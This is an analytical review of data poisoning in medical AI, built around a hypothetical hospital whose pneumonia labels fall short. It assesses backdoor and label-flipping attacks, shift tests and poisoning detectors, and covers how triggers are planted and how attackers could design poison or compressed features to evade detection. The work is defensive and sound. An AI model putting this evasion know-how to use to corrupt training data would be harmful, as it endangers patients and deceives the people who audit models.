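In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI systems regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They apply this to language models, image models, reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn from rewards) and federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records.

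The evidence is narrower than this list suggests. It comes from laboratory experiments, as Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge, and much of it is not about medicine. The review cites a later version of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) for the claim that image models need about the same number of poisoned samples whether they learn from 10,000 or a million images. *BadNets* begins with a model that reads handwritten digits. It also considers an attacker who trains the whole model for somebody else. That attacker has much more power than a hospital employee who can add a few hundred images.

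Other entries in the review's table of evidence have similar problems. For vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, the table cites a 2018 paper. For federated language models, it cites an experiment that Souly and colleagues describe as an attack on T5, a general text model, in which 100 examples taught the model to treat chosen phrases as negative. The low end of the range also doesn't always hold, since 100 documents weren't enough in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

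The most important gap in the argument is that evidence about backdoors may not apply to attacks on a whole patient group. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in the clean data, so very few clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. But if an attacker mislabels children's X-rays without adding a trigger, every correctly labelled X-ray of a sick child counteracts the attack. The harm should then depend on the fraction of labels changed. At Hospital C, 300 false labels would cover 75% of pneumonia cases if there were 400, but only 7.5% if there were 4,000. With 4,000 cases, a child whose X-ray deserved a score of 80% would still get 74%. This is only a prediction, because Kulkarni and colleagues didn't vary the size of their dataset, but it is a good reason not to apply the 100–500 figure to their kind of attack.

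The same objection applies to the hypothetical example that opens the review. An insider adds 250 poisoned images to a dataset of a million, and a radiology model starts to miss early lung cancer in certain demographic groups. The errors resemble known inequalities in healthcare, so nobody discovers the cause for years. People could quite plausibly mistake sabotage for ordinary bias, but it is less plausible that 250 images would be enough if the only trigger is membership of the group, because a dataset of a million images could contain thousands of correctly labelled cancers from the same group.

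The figure of 100 to 500 is best read as a plausible range for planting a backdoor in some kinds of model. For medical models, Joe and colleagues report their results as a share of the training records, and Kulkarni and colleagues report theirs as a share of one group's pneumonia labels. Neither study shows that a fixed number is enough whatever the scale.

### Whether it has happened

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data of a medical model in clinical use. Searches of the web, news reports and the medical literature database PubMed found none, but they didn't include the specialised databases that log AI incidents. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight attack scenarios as projections rather than documented incidents. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview about the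 review, Abtahi answered "No" when asked whether such attacks are currently happening in healthcare.

One web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), appears to report a real attack. It describes a "confirmed" incident at an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England, in which somebody altered an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays so that a screening model would miss disease. The page is unsigned, and no press report or statement from the NHS or a regulator seems to support it. Even if the incident took place, it wasn't data poisoning, because the attacker altered images on their way to a model that had already been trained.

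## Testing whether the patient mix explains the anomaly

Hospital C's patients are much younger than those at the other hospitals, and in this example young patients have less pneumonia. Its pneumonia rate should therefore be lower even if nobody tampered with the labels, and a team can estimate how much lower. A sensible order is to compare single variables such as age, compare whole records, adjust for any patient differences, and then investigate whatever the adjustment doesn't explain.

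### Comparing one variable at a time

A standardised difference expresses the gap between two groups relative to how much patients vary within each group. For mean age, one divides the difference in means by the typical standard deviation of the two groups. For a share of patients, such as the share under 20, the formula is:

d = (p₁ − p₂) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 2)

At Hospital C, 80% of patients are under 20, compared with 5% elsewhere, so the standardized difference d is about 2.3. For the pneumonia label (5% against 24.5%), the absolute value of d is about 0.57. Statisticians often treat values below 0.1 as negligible, so both gaps are large. But comparing means can miss large differences in patient mix. A hospital that treats only newborns and 80-year-olds could have the same mean age as one that treats only 40-year-olds.

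The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) use in *Failing Loudly*, compares the whole distribution of a variable between two groups. For every age, the test calculates the share of each group that is that age or younger, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Because 80% of Hospital C's patients and 5% of the others are under 20, the statistic is at least 0.75. The test converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same population. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

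Smaller gaps count as significant when the samples are larger. With 200 X-rays from Hospital C and 38,000 from elsewhere, the largest gap would have to reach about 10 percentage points to be significant. About 3 points would be enough with 2,000 X-rays from Hospital C, and 0.3 points with two datasets of 500,000 each. A 0.3-point gap in the age distribution is very unlikely to matter to a pneumonia model, so the team should look at the size of a difference as well as its p-value. The standardised difference is useful for this because it doesn't grow with sample size.

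Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a team tests 20 unrelated variables that don't differ, using a threshold of 0.05, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This cautious correction can miss small but real differences.

Single-variable tests, even perfect ones, would miss differences in how variables combine. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, half the patients are children and 20% of all patients have pneumonia, but only children have it at one hospital and only adults have it at the other. The age mix and pneumonia rate are the same at both, but a model would learn a very different relationship between age and pneumonia from each hospital.

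### Comparing whole records

One way to catch such combinations is to train a classifier to predict which dataset a record came from. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) take equal numbers of records from two datasets, label each record with its source and shuffle them. They train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both datasets come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%.

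For Hospital C, the team could combine its 2,000 records with 2,000 random ones from elsewhere, train a program on half of them to tell which records are Hospital C's, and test it on the other half. If the team used all 38,000 records from elsewhere, a program that always guessed "another hospital" would be right 95% of the time. With equal samples, the rule "under 20 means Hospital C" would be right for 80% of Hospital C's patients and 95% of the others, or 87.5% overall. The test would confirm that the batches differ, which the team already knew. It would be more informative if the team first matched the two samples on age, because high accuracy would then mean that something else differs too.

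Whether an accuracy is significant also depends on the number of test records, n. If the datasets are identical, the accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). The threshold for significance is therefore 51.8% with 2,000 test records and 50.3% with 100,000. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. With the classifier's true accuracy fixed at 51%, the power rises from about 16% with 1,000 test records to 64% with 10,000 and almost 100% with 100,000.

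In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested the classifier on a collection of 130,486 retinal images. They compared it with a kernel test, which measures the distance between two sets of images in a learned summary of them, and with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs of a model that grades diabetic eye disease. With 500 images from each dataset for training and 500 for testing, the classifier always detected a switch to lower-quality images or to patients with other conditions such as cataracts. But it needed 30,000 training images to detect a switch to only female patients 79% of the time, and the other two tests failed to detect that switch. A test that finds no shift may therefore be too weak to detect one. Koch and colleagues also caution that a shift doesn't necessarily make a model perform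 worse.

A bigger problem is that these tests usually use only the images, so they can't detect label poisoning. The team could give the classifier the labels as well, but this may not help much. Suppose two batches of 2,000 images are alike except that somebody changed 150 pneumonia labels in one. Even a classifier that recognised every case of pneumonia could match only 53.75% of the images to the right batch, and a realistic one would do worse.

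An attacker who alters images could also exploit a step in most of these tests that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Very different images can end up with the same list. Rabanser and colleagues think a shift is very unlikely to escape detection this way by accident, but they say their approach isn't meant to defend against worst-case attacks.

### How much pneumonia to expect at Hospital C

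Age standardisation estimates how many pneumonia labels Hospital C would have if its patients received them at the same rate as patients of the same age elsewhere.

| Age | X-rays at Hospital C | Pneumonia rate elsewhere | Expected pneumonia labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1,600 | 10% | 160 |
| 20–59 | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 60 or over | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 2,000 | 24.5% | 250 |

The expected rate is 250 out of 2,000, or 12.5%, so age explains 12 of the 19.5 percentage points between Hospital C and the other hospitals. But Hospital C has only 100 pneumonia labels, 150 fewer than expected. That shortfall is about eight times the typical variation from chance, which is about 18 labels after allowing for uncertainty in the other hospitals' rates.

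If Hospital C had recorded a rate of 12%, it would have 240 pneumonia labels. A shortfall of 10 would be well within chance variation, and the team could reasonably say that age explains the low rate. This still wouldn't prove that the labels are clean, since an attacker could have lowered a higher true rate to 12%.

The age bands may also be too wide. "Under 20" covers both newborns and 19-year-olds. If Hospital C mostly treats toddlers and the other hospitals' young patients are mostly teenagers, 10% may be the wrong rate to apply. Narrower bands would help, but the other hospitals have only 1,900 patients under 20 between them, and few of those may be toddlers.

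Images have far too many variables for a table like this one. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) offers a more general method. The team names a "context" that it is happy to let vary, such as age, and the method looks for differences that a change of context can't explain. An ordinary permutation test randomly reassigns records to hospitals many times and checks how often this produces a difference as large as the real one. Cobb and Van Looveren make the reassignment depend on the context. In this dataset, a record would go to Hospital C with a probability of 1,600/3,500, or about 46%, if the patient was under 20, and about 0.5% if the patient was 60 or over. Each reshuffled batch keeps roughly the real age mix, so a difference in age alone shouldn't set off an alarm.

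The method requires overlap, meaning that patients of every relevant age could appear in either group. If Hospital C were the only hospital that treated infants, no adjustment could show whether its infants were unusual for their age.

### Where the missing 150 could have gone

The team should first check which age groups are missing labels. If the adults at Hospital C have their expected 90 pneumonia labels, then only 10 of the 1,600 young patients have one, a rate of 0.6% instead of 10%. That suggests a cause specific to the young, such as the way children's doctors write reports or an attack on that group. If every age band instead has 40% of its expected labels, with 64 among the young and 24 and 12 in the two adult bands, that suggests something that affects the whole hospital.

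Referral patterns could easily do that. Suppose 1,200 of Hospital C's X-rays were routine checks before surgery, with almost no pneumonia, and the other 800 had the expected rate of 12.5%. That would give about 100 cases. If the records include the reason for each X-ray, the team can adjust for it in the same way as for age.

The ages may also be wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can drop because people listen less or because a failed link between databases fills in zeros. The two look the same in the data, but only a real drop in listening makes customers more likely to leave.

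Leest and colleagues tested a method that reweights old data on the assumption that the customers changed. When behaviour had changed, the method estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with an average error of 0.01. When the link had failed, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that the score hadn't changed.

Age standardisation can go wrong in the same way. Some of Hospital C's "young" patients might be adults whose missing birth dates were recorded as an age of 0. If there were 400 of them, correcting their ages would raise the expected count from 250 to about 311, assuming the average adult rate elsewhere, and make the shortfall larger.

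Labelling practice is another possible explanation, and there may be no clearly correct standard to judge it against. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an independent panel that regraded knee X-rays for arthritis and gave an average grade of 1.43, compared with 1.22 in the original labels. The original labels may have been wrong, or the panel may just have been stricter.

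Tampering would also fit the numbers. If 250 patients really had pneumonia, an attacker would have had to change 60% of their labels. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) explains that the relation between inputs and labels can change because of a changed causal process, an unmeasured factor or the selection of patients, and that all three have the same statistical signature. More elaborate tests can narrow down the type of shift, but they can't show whether anyone caused it deliberately.

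### Separating a change in disease from a change in images

A drop in the share of X-rays that a model flags could mean that fewer patients are sick or that the images look different. Roschewitz and colleagues try to tell these apart by combining two kinds of evidence. (The 2025 version of their paper also corrects the definition of prevalence shift.)

They begin by comparing a reference dataset with a new one in two ways. They run Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the diagnostic model's outputs, and they run a kernel test on image features from a separate neural network, which learned to summarise images without using labels. If either comparison finds a shift, they estimate the prevalence in the new dataset from the model's outputs. Then they resample the reference dataset so that it has the same prevalence, and repeat the comparison:

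- If the image features no longer differ, they call it a prevalence shift.
- If the features still differ, they conclude that there is a covariate shift. They call it a mixed shift if the model's outputs differed before the resampling and match after it.

Outputs and features complement each other as evidence. On chest X-rays, Roschewitz and colleagues detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women from the outputs alone, no better than the false alarm rate. The features worked well for detecting these changes but were less reliable for changes in prevalence.

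They tested the full method on PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection; EMBED, an American mammogram collection; and three combined sets of retinal images from the US, India and France. They created shifts by changing the share of women or the mix of diagnoses, scanners or image sources. In the 2025 results, with 500 test images (or 250 mammography exams), the method correctly identified an average of 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts. It identified 75% of the mixed shifts in which both the share of women and the prevalence changed.

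Those are good results for a method that needs no labels from the new dataset. But the method gets mixed shifts wrong more often than any other type, and a mixed shift is probably the most relevant type for Hospital C, where both the ages and the pneumonia rate differ. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test a change in age. They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a covariate shift caused by different patients from one caused by different scanners.

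The method ignores the new labels, so it can't detect changes to them directly, but its estimate of prevalence could still serve as an outside check. Suppose the team trains a model on the other hospitals and uses it to estimate how many of Hospital C's patients have pneumonia. An estimate near 5% would suggest that they really are healthier than expected, while an estimate near 12.5% would cast doubt on the labels. But the estimate assumes that sick patients at Hospital C look like sick patients at the other hospitals, and that healthy patients do too. Models trained mostly on adults often produce false positives in young children, so the estimate for a children's hospital could be too high.

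### Testing each link separately

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use conditional independence tests to break a shift into parts. They first draw a diagram of what influences what. In their skin disease example, age and sex affect which disease a patient has, and all three affect the photographs. They then test whether the place the data came from directly affects each of these.

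To test the diagnoses, for example, they compare two places after adjusting for age and sex. They train a classifier to predict the place from age and sex, and use its predictions to give more weight to patients whose age and sex are rare in one place. After weighting, both groups have about the same mix of ages and sexes. If the average diagnosis rates still differ, the place has an effect that age and sex don't explain. They repeat this on many random resamples of the data to obtain a p-value.

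They applied the tests to a model trained on skin cases from 17 sites in two US states. Its accuracy varied between age groups by about 1 percentage point on the US data, but by almost 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US data. After adjustment for age and sex, the rates of 3 out of 27 diagnostic categories still differed significantly, and the images differed even after further adjustment for diagnosis, so an explanation based on age alone would have been wrong.

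Their second example compared 17,641 patients in general intensive care units with 10,442 in cardiac units, using a model that predicts stays of more than three days. Rates of five other illnesses differed after adjustment for age and sex, and treatments differed after further adjustment. The length-of-stay label didn't differ significantly after adjustment for all these factors. The reason for admission probably caused much of the shift, but the data didn't include it. Hospital C would have the same problem if nobody had recorded why its patients needed X-rays.

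At Hospital C, adjusting the labels for age would show, much as the table above does, that the hospital has an effect beyond age. Schrouff and colleagues call this "label shift", whether it comes from a real difference in disease or a difference in how people assign labels. A significant result wouldn't show whether the children were healthy or their labels had been changed. A non-significant result doesn't establish that a relation is the same in both places, and Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the tests to find possible problems, not to certify that there are none.

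In one of their own checks, they deliberately removed some younger patients with a particular skin condition from one dataset, and the tests correctly found that both age and diagnosis had changed. The results would have been the same if the clinic had seen fewer of those patients, so the tests could not show whether the removal was deliberate.

### Errors that lean in one direction

If two hospitals label the same findings differently, models trained on their data should make opposite mistakes on each other's data. In her Delft University of Technology thesis, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, Ianatchkova (2026) tests for this by training a model on each dataset and running it on the other. She calculates the "net direction", the share of predictions above the recorded label minus the share below it. If hospital B calls more borderline cases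 diseased than hospital A, the model from A should predict too little disease at B, and the model from B too much at A.

Ianatchkova tried this on 6,724 hip X-rays with arthritis grades from 0 to 4. Dataset A counted grade 2 and above as arthritis. Dataset B used the same images but counted grade 1 and above. For comparison, she made other versions of B by either removing 80% of the grade 0 images to change the prevalence or blurring the images and lowering their contrast.

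| Change in dataset B | Accuracy at telling A from B | Net direction, A's model on B | Net direction, B's model on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for arthritis | 51% | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Lower threshold and fewer grade 0 images | not stated | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| Blurred images with less contrast | 100% | above 0 | above 0 |

A's model already had a net direction of 0.12 on its own test images, so the figures should be compared with 0.12, not zero. Lowering the threshold moved one model down by 0.14 and the other up by 0.06. Removing grade 0 images without changing the threshold gave small values that were similar in both directions. The pattern fits the theory, but the upward movement is small, and Ianatchkova advises against relying on net direction alone. She also created the shifts herself, one or two at a time, whereas real hospitals may differ in patients, scanners and labelling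 at once.

In her simulations, a change in how the disease appears in the inputs partly resembled a change in labelling. This is a serious complication for Hospital C. If a model from the other hospitals predicts more pneumonia there than the labels record, it may be misclassifying normal parts of a child's chest as disease.

Tampering would produce the same pattern as a strict radiologist. Suppose 250 patients at Hospital C have pneumonia, but only 100 are labelled as having it. A perfect model from elsewhere would flag all 250, giving a net direction of 150/2,000, or 0.075, while a model trained on Hospital C's labels would tend to miss pneumonia elsewhere. Both results would be the same whether radiologists left 150 mild cases unlabelled or an attacker changed 150 labels. The severity of those cases might help tell these apart, because a strict radiologist should mostly leave borderline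 cases unlabelled, while random label changes would also affect obvious ones. Experts could check this by rereading the images, although an attacker who expected this could change only the borderline labels.

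## What tampering detectors assume and why they flag rare patients

After age standardisation, Hospital C is still about 150 pneumonia labels short. Security researchers have written programs that search training data for signs of tampering. Every such program assumes that poisoned records differ from genuine ones in a particular way, and children in a mostly adult dataset often differ from the other records in the same way. A team that deletes whatever the program flags might therefore delete genuine records of children.

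### Backdoors that nobody planted

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data. In their first example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the "cat" labels. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a backdoor, but each altered training picture is correctly labelled and could have been an ordinary photograph of a cat in a hat.

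Their second example uses the original ImageNet, with no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on this dataset predict "tennis ball". They also mention earlier work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in which adding antlers to other images made models more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could exploit either pattern, even though nobody planted it.

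Something similar could happen at Hospital C if its radiographers marked the patient's right side with a round "R" while the other hospitals used a square one. Since 95% of Hospital C's X-rays are labeled "no pneumonia", a model might learn to treat the round marker as a sign of health. Anyone who knew this could add a round marker to a sick patient's X-ray to make the model more likely to label it "no pneumonia". An attacker could also create the same link on purpose by adding round markers to healthy patients' X-rays in the training data. The accidental and deliberate versions of the dataset could be identical, so no program that reads only the dataset could tell which one came from an attacker.

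This rules out a detector that works on every possible dataset. A detector could still work well against common attacks if its assumption holds for the data.

### What the main detectors look for

Many detectors assume that poisoned records form a separate group inside the model. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Activation clustering sorts all the images with one label into two groups by their activations. A small group is suspicious because the model may recognise most "no pneumonia" images by their clear lungs and the poisoned ones by their trigger. Another method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each image by its distance from the average along that direction.

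According to Cinà and colleagues, such methods assume that poisoned records must differ from the rest of the training data to have an effect. But honest records can differ too, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poisoned records that don't stand out.

Other detectors assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch. Some examine the trained model and try to reconstruct a trigger that would change its answers. A large or natural-looking trigger, like the hat, can get past a detector that expects a small one. Low poisoning rates also make detection harder. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that the accuracy of one such detector, UNICORN, falls from 95% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 54% at 0.1%, and that of another, BTI-DBF, falls from 100% to 72%. In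 the team's 40,000 X-rays, 0.1% would be 40 images.

A detector can also assume that training on poisoned records doesn't help the model with clean ones. Inverse self-paced learning relies on this assumption, which can fail if the attacker keeps the labels correct. The detector could also flag honest data, because training on X-rays of infants may do little to help a model read X-rays of adults.

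Some defences skip detection and guarantee that no attack below a certain size could have changed the model's answer. They rely on common features being enough for good predictions. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, because many useful features appear in only a few training examples. The assumption seems especially doubtful for a rare disease or a small age group.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model with its earlier versions and having radiologists review the cases where the new version disagrees with the old ones about a particular demographic group. Nobody has validated this proposal, and it would send many children's X-rays for review if the new version were the first trained on children's X-rays. Those reviews would take up radiologists' time but do less harm than automatic deletion.

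### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k of its training images have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the image's recorded label, and the average covers many models, none of which saw the image during training. The strength of the feature is:

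s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much one more training example with the feature changes the model's output on other images that have it. If the average margin is 1.0 when 10 training images have the round marker and 1.3 when 11 do, the marker's strength at k = 10 is 0.3. A patch of grass in a photograph would have a strength close to zero.

Khaddaj and colleagues reason that a backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because the model doesn't give the attacker's answer with none of them and does with all of them, so the output must rise in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and they see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. This makes sense for someone who wants to remove the most dangerous feature, but it is less helpful to a team that wants to know whether anybody tampered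 with the data, because the strongest feature in an untampered dataset could be a child's skeleton.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10, each usually half the dataset. From these models they calculated how much each training image affects the output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another. They proved that an exact search finds the poisoned images if their assumptions hold. Even a simplified version of that search took days, so they used a faster approximation. They then deleted the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrained the model.

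The table gives the retrained models' accuracy on images with the trigger, in four of the eight experiments. On images without the trigger, the undefended models were about 87% accurate.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 11% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
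| 5%, correct labels | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| 10%, correct labels | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

The strongest-feature method restored accuracy to 83–85% in all eight experiments. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six but much worse in one, so the new method's main advantage is consistency.

The assumption failed once, when Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the dataset already contained so much poison that one more example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. They solved this by training on smaller subsets. They could see the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, but a hospital wouldn't know which of its images were poisoned.

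The method also deletes many clean images. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned and the team removed 10%, at least 85% of the deleted images were clean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the experiments, but average accuracy can stay high even when a small group has been removed. Removing 10% of the 40,000 X-rays would delete 4,000, which is more than the total number of patients under 20 (3,500).

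### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that if poisoning works, a statistical test can detect it, however clever the attacker is.

In their definition, an attacker picks some records from a dataset, changes their inputs and labels, and puts them back. Both the selection and the changes can be partly or wholly random. The definition covers label poisoning, since the attacker can leave the inputs unchanged and alter only the labels, but it doesn't cover adding new records.

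The Conformal Separability Test compares a dataset known to be clean with one that may be poisoned. For a new X-ray, it gives each possible label a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference cases that fit the model at least as badly as the X-ray would with that label. The labels whose p-values exceed a threshold r form the X-ray's prediction set.

Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the attacker wants the answer "no pneumonia". The attack counts as effective on this X-ray if it meets two conditions:

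- Judged by the clean data, "no pneumonia" has a p-value below r and is less plausible than "pneumonia".
- Judged by the poisoned data, "no pneumonia" is the only label with a p-value above r.

The clean prediction set then leaves out "no pneumonia" and the poisoned set contains nothing else, so the sets have no label in common. This would be unusual if both datasets were clean. Each set misses the correct label at most a fraction r of the time, so the sets can be disjoint in at most 2r of cases, or 10% if r is 0.05. (Esfandiari and colleagues give a slightly lower limit of 9.75%, but they get it by treating two overlapping sequences of data as independent.)

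The proof is less surprising because its definition of an effective attack already includes the change the test looks for. If label poisoning lowers the model's confidence that a child has pneumonia from 80% to 40%, both labels may stay in the prediction set. In that case, the attack wouldn't count as effective on that child, even if the model now missed the pneumonia.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning rate, the test missed at most 1.4% of 500 images with the trigger and wrongly flagged 1.6% of 500 clean ones. On traffic signs, it missed between 1.4% and 14.3%, depending on the threshold, and raised no false alarms. Esfandiari and colleagues didn't test medical images.

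The two results don't conflict, because Khaddaj and colleagues consider someone who has only the suspicious dataset, while Esfandiari and colleagues assume a clean one is also available. If the team had a trusted copy of Hospital C's data without the round markers, it could see that somebody had added them. Esfandiari and colleagues object that an attacker can design around assumptions like the one about the strongest feature. That criticism is fair, but having trusted data is also an assumption, and although it is harder for an attacker to get around, it is also harder for a hospital to satisfy.

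The trusted data must also come from the same kinds of patients. If the clean dataset contains only adults and the new one adds children from Hospital C, the first model may confidently classify an infant's thymus as disease while the second confidently classifies it as normal. Their prediction sets would be disjoint even though nobody had poisoned the data. To avoid this, the team would need children's X-rays with labels it already trusts, which it doesn't have.

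### Why children can look like poison

Detectors can do very well on chest X-rays when the trigger is simple. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of tiny versions of the Guangzhou children's X-rays. Tamang put a white square in the corner of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images and changed their labels from "pneumonia" to "normal". Clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms in five runs on clean data.

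The results on CIFAR-10 were less reliable. Clustering caught 92% of the poison at the 1% rate and 96% at the 5% rate, but none at the 10% rate, where the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Clustering probably failed there because Tamang's version ignores the smaller cluster if it makes up more than 35% of its class. Each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 starts with 10% of the images, so moving another 10% into one class makes that class half poison. Spectral signatures also did little better than guessing at the 10% rate, and Tamang couldn't explain why.

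The 35% limit exists because the algorithm always splits a class in two, even if the class is clean. Even with the limit, clustering wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data. Tamang suggests that ordinary subtypes within a class may be the cause. PneumoniaMNIST can't show whether children in an adult dataset would be flagged this way, because all its patients are young children.

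This could easily happen in the team's dataset. Patients under 20 account for between 10% and 11% of the 30,590 X-rays labeled "no pneumonia". If clustering split this class by age, the young group would be well below the limit, and the method would flag more than 3,200 X-rays. These might include the 150 with suspected false labels, but about 3,000 would be correctly labeled.

The split might also follow something other than age. Islam and Fleischer (2024), in *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP*, mapped the ChestX-ray14 dataset with a program that places similar images near one another. The main division was between X-rays taken from behind the patient and those taken from the front. One small, separate cluster consisted of 46 X-rays of a single patient and one of somebody else. Others contained images with dark borders, or side views that didn't belong in the collection.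 All of these clusters can be explained without tampering.

Whether an image is an outlier also depends on the network used to summarise it. When Islam and Fleischer summarised CheXpert images with a network trained on everyday photographs, a group of damaged X-rays separated from the rest. Networks trained on chest X-rays left the same images scattered among the normal ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes detectors that measure how far an image lies from the average training image. One of their tasks is to tell children's chest X-rays from adults'. Flagging a child's X-ray is sensible when a model has learned only from adults. One measure the paper uses is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton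 and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor detector that uses the same distance to find images with a trigger. A high score could therefore mean either that the patient is a child or that the image contains a trigger.

### What deleting the flagged records does

The clearest evidence on rare groups comes from pictures of birds and celebrities. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence called EPIc on both. During training, each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and EPIc removes examples whose direction few others share. One dataset has land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and its smallest group is water birds on land. The other has photographs of celebrities, and its smallest group is blond men.

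EPIc removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed most of the smallest group of clean examples. To measure the harm, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared EPIc with a version that could not delete rare examples. On the celebrity photographs, ordinary EPIc lowered accuracy in the worst-performing group from 54.8% to 40.5%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 94%, so a hospital that judged such a defence by that measure would see almost none of the harm. Across the experiments, accuracy in the worst group fell by between 3.2 and 14.3 percentage points.

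They also found the reverse problem. Some training methods try to help rare groups by giving extra weight to examples the model gets wrong. On the celebrity photographs, one such method selected 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poison for extra weight. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison from being upweighted. A team that used this method to help children could strengthen an attack.

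Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a result about loss, a measure of how badly the model fits an example. Under certain conditions, mislabelled examples from the model's easiest group will usually have a higher loss than honest examples from any group, so a method based on loss can't boost the hardest honest cases without boosting the poison too. This is narrower than their claim that such methods can't separate rare groups from poison, because a defender who knew where to set the threshold could still remove most of the poison and keep most of the rare patients. Finding that threshold is hard in practice, and in the experiments EPIc removed poison and rare patients at similar rates.

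Other scores have the same weakness. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) notes that measures of a model's uncertainty can be equally high for mislabelled records and for rare, correctly labelled ones. It also warns that one cleaning method may look better than another just because it removes a different number of records, so a fair comparison should have each method remove the same number.

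Bi and colleagues recommend checking false alarms within each honest subgroup. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 400 of the 40,000 X-rays, a false alarm rate of 1%. If 350 of the 400 belong to patients under 20, it flags 10% of young patients and only 0.14% of everyone else.

One remedy is to compare infants with infants. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) searches for outliers separately within each subgroup and class, then retrains the model and tests each possible deletion on clean validation data. This should spare many rare patients, but it requires recorded ages, enough patients in each group and some trusted labels. It could also fail badly if an attacker changed most of the labels in a group. If 250 patients at Hospital C have pneumonia and 150 of them have false labels, a program that compared only these patients' labels would find the 100 correct ones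 in the minority.

Given all this, a team should treat a detector's output as a list of X-rays to look at, not a list to delete.

### Rereading a sample without the labels

Experts can check labels directly by rereading the X-rays. To estimate how many labels are wrong, they need a random sample, because errors should be more common among the X-rays that a detector flags. The sample should include "no pneumonia" X-rays from Hospital C and from patients of similar ages elsewhere. The team should hide the hospital's name and any distinctive markers, and mix in some X-rays labelled "pneumonia" so that the readers can't guess the expected answer.

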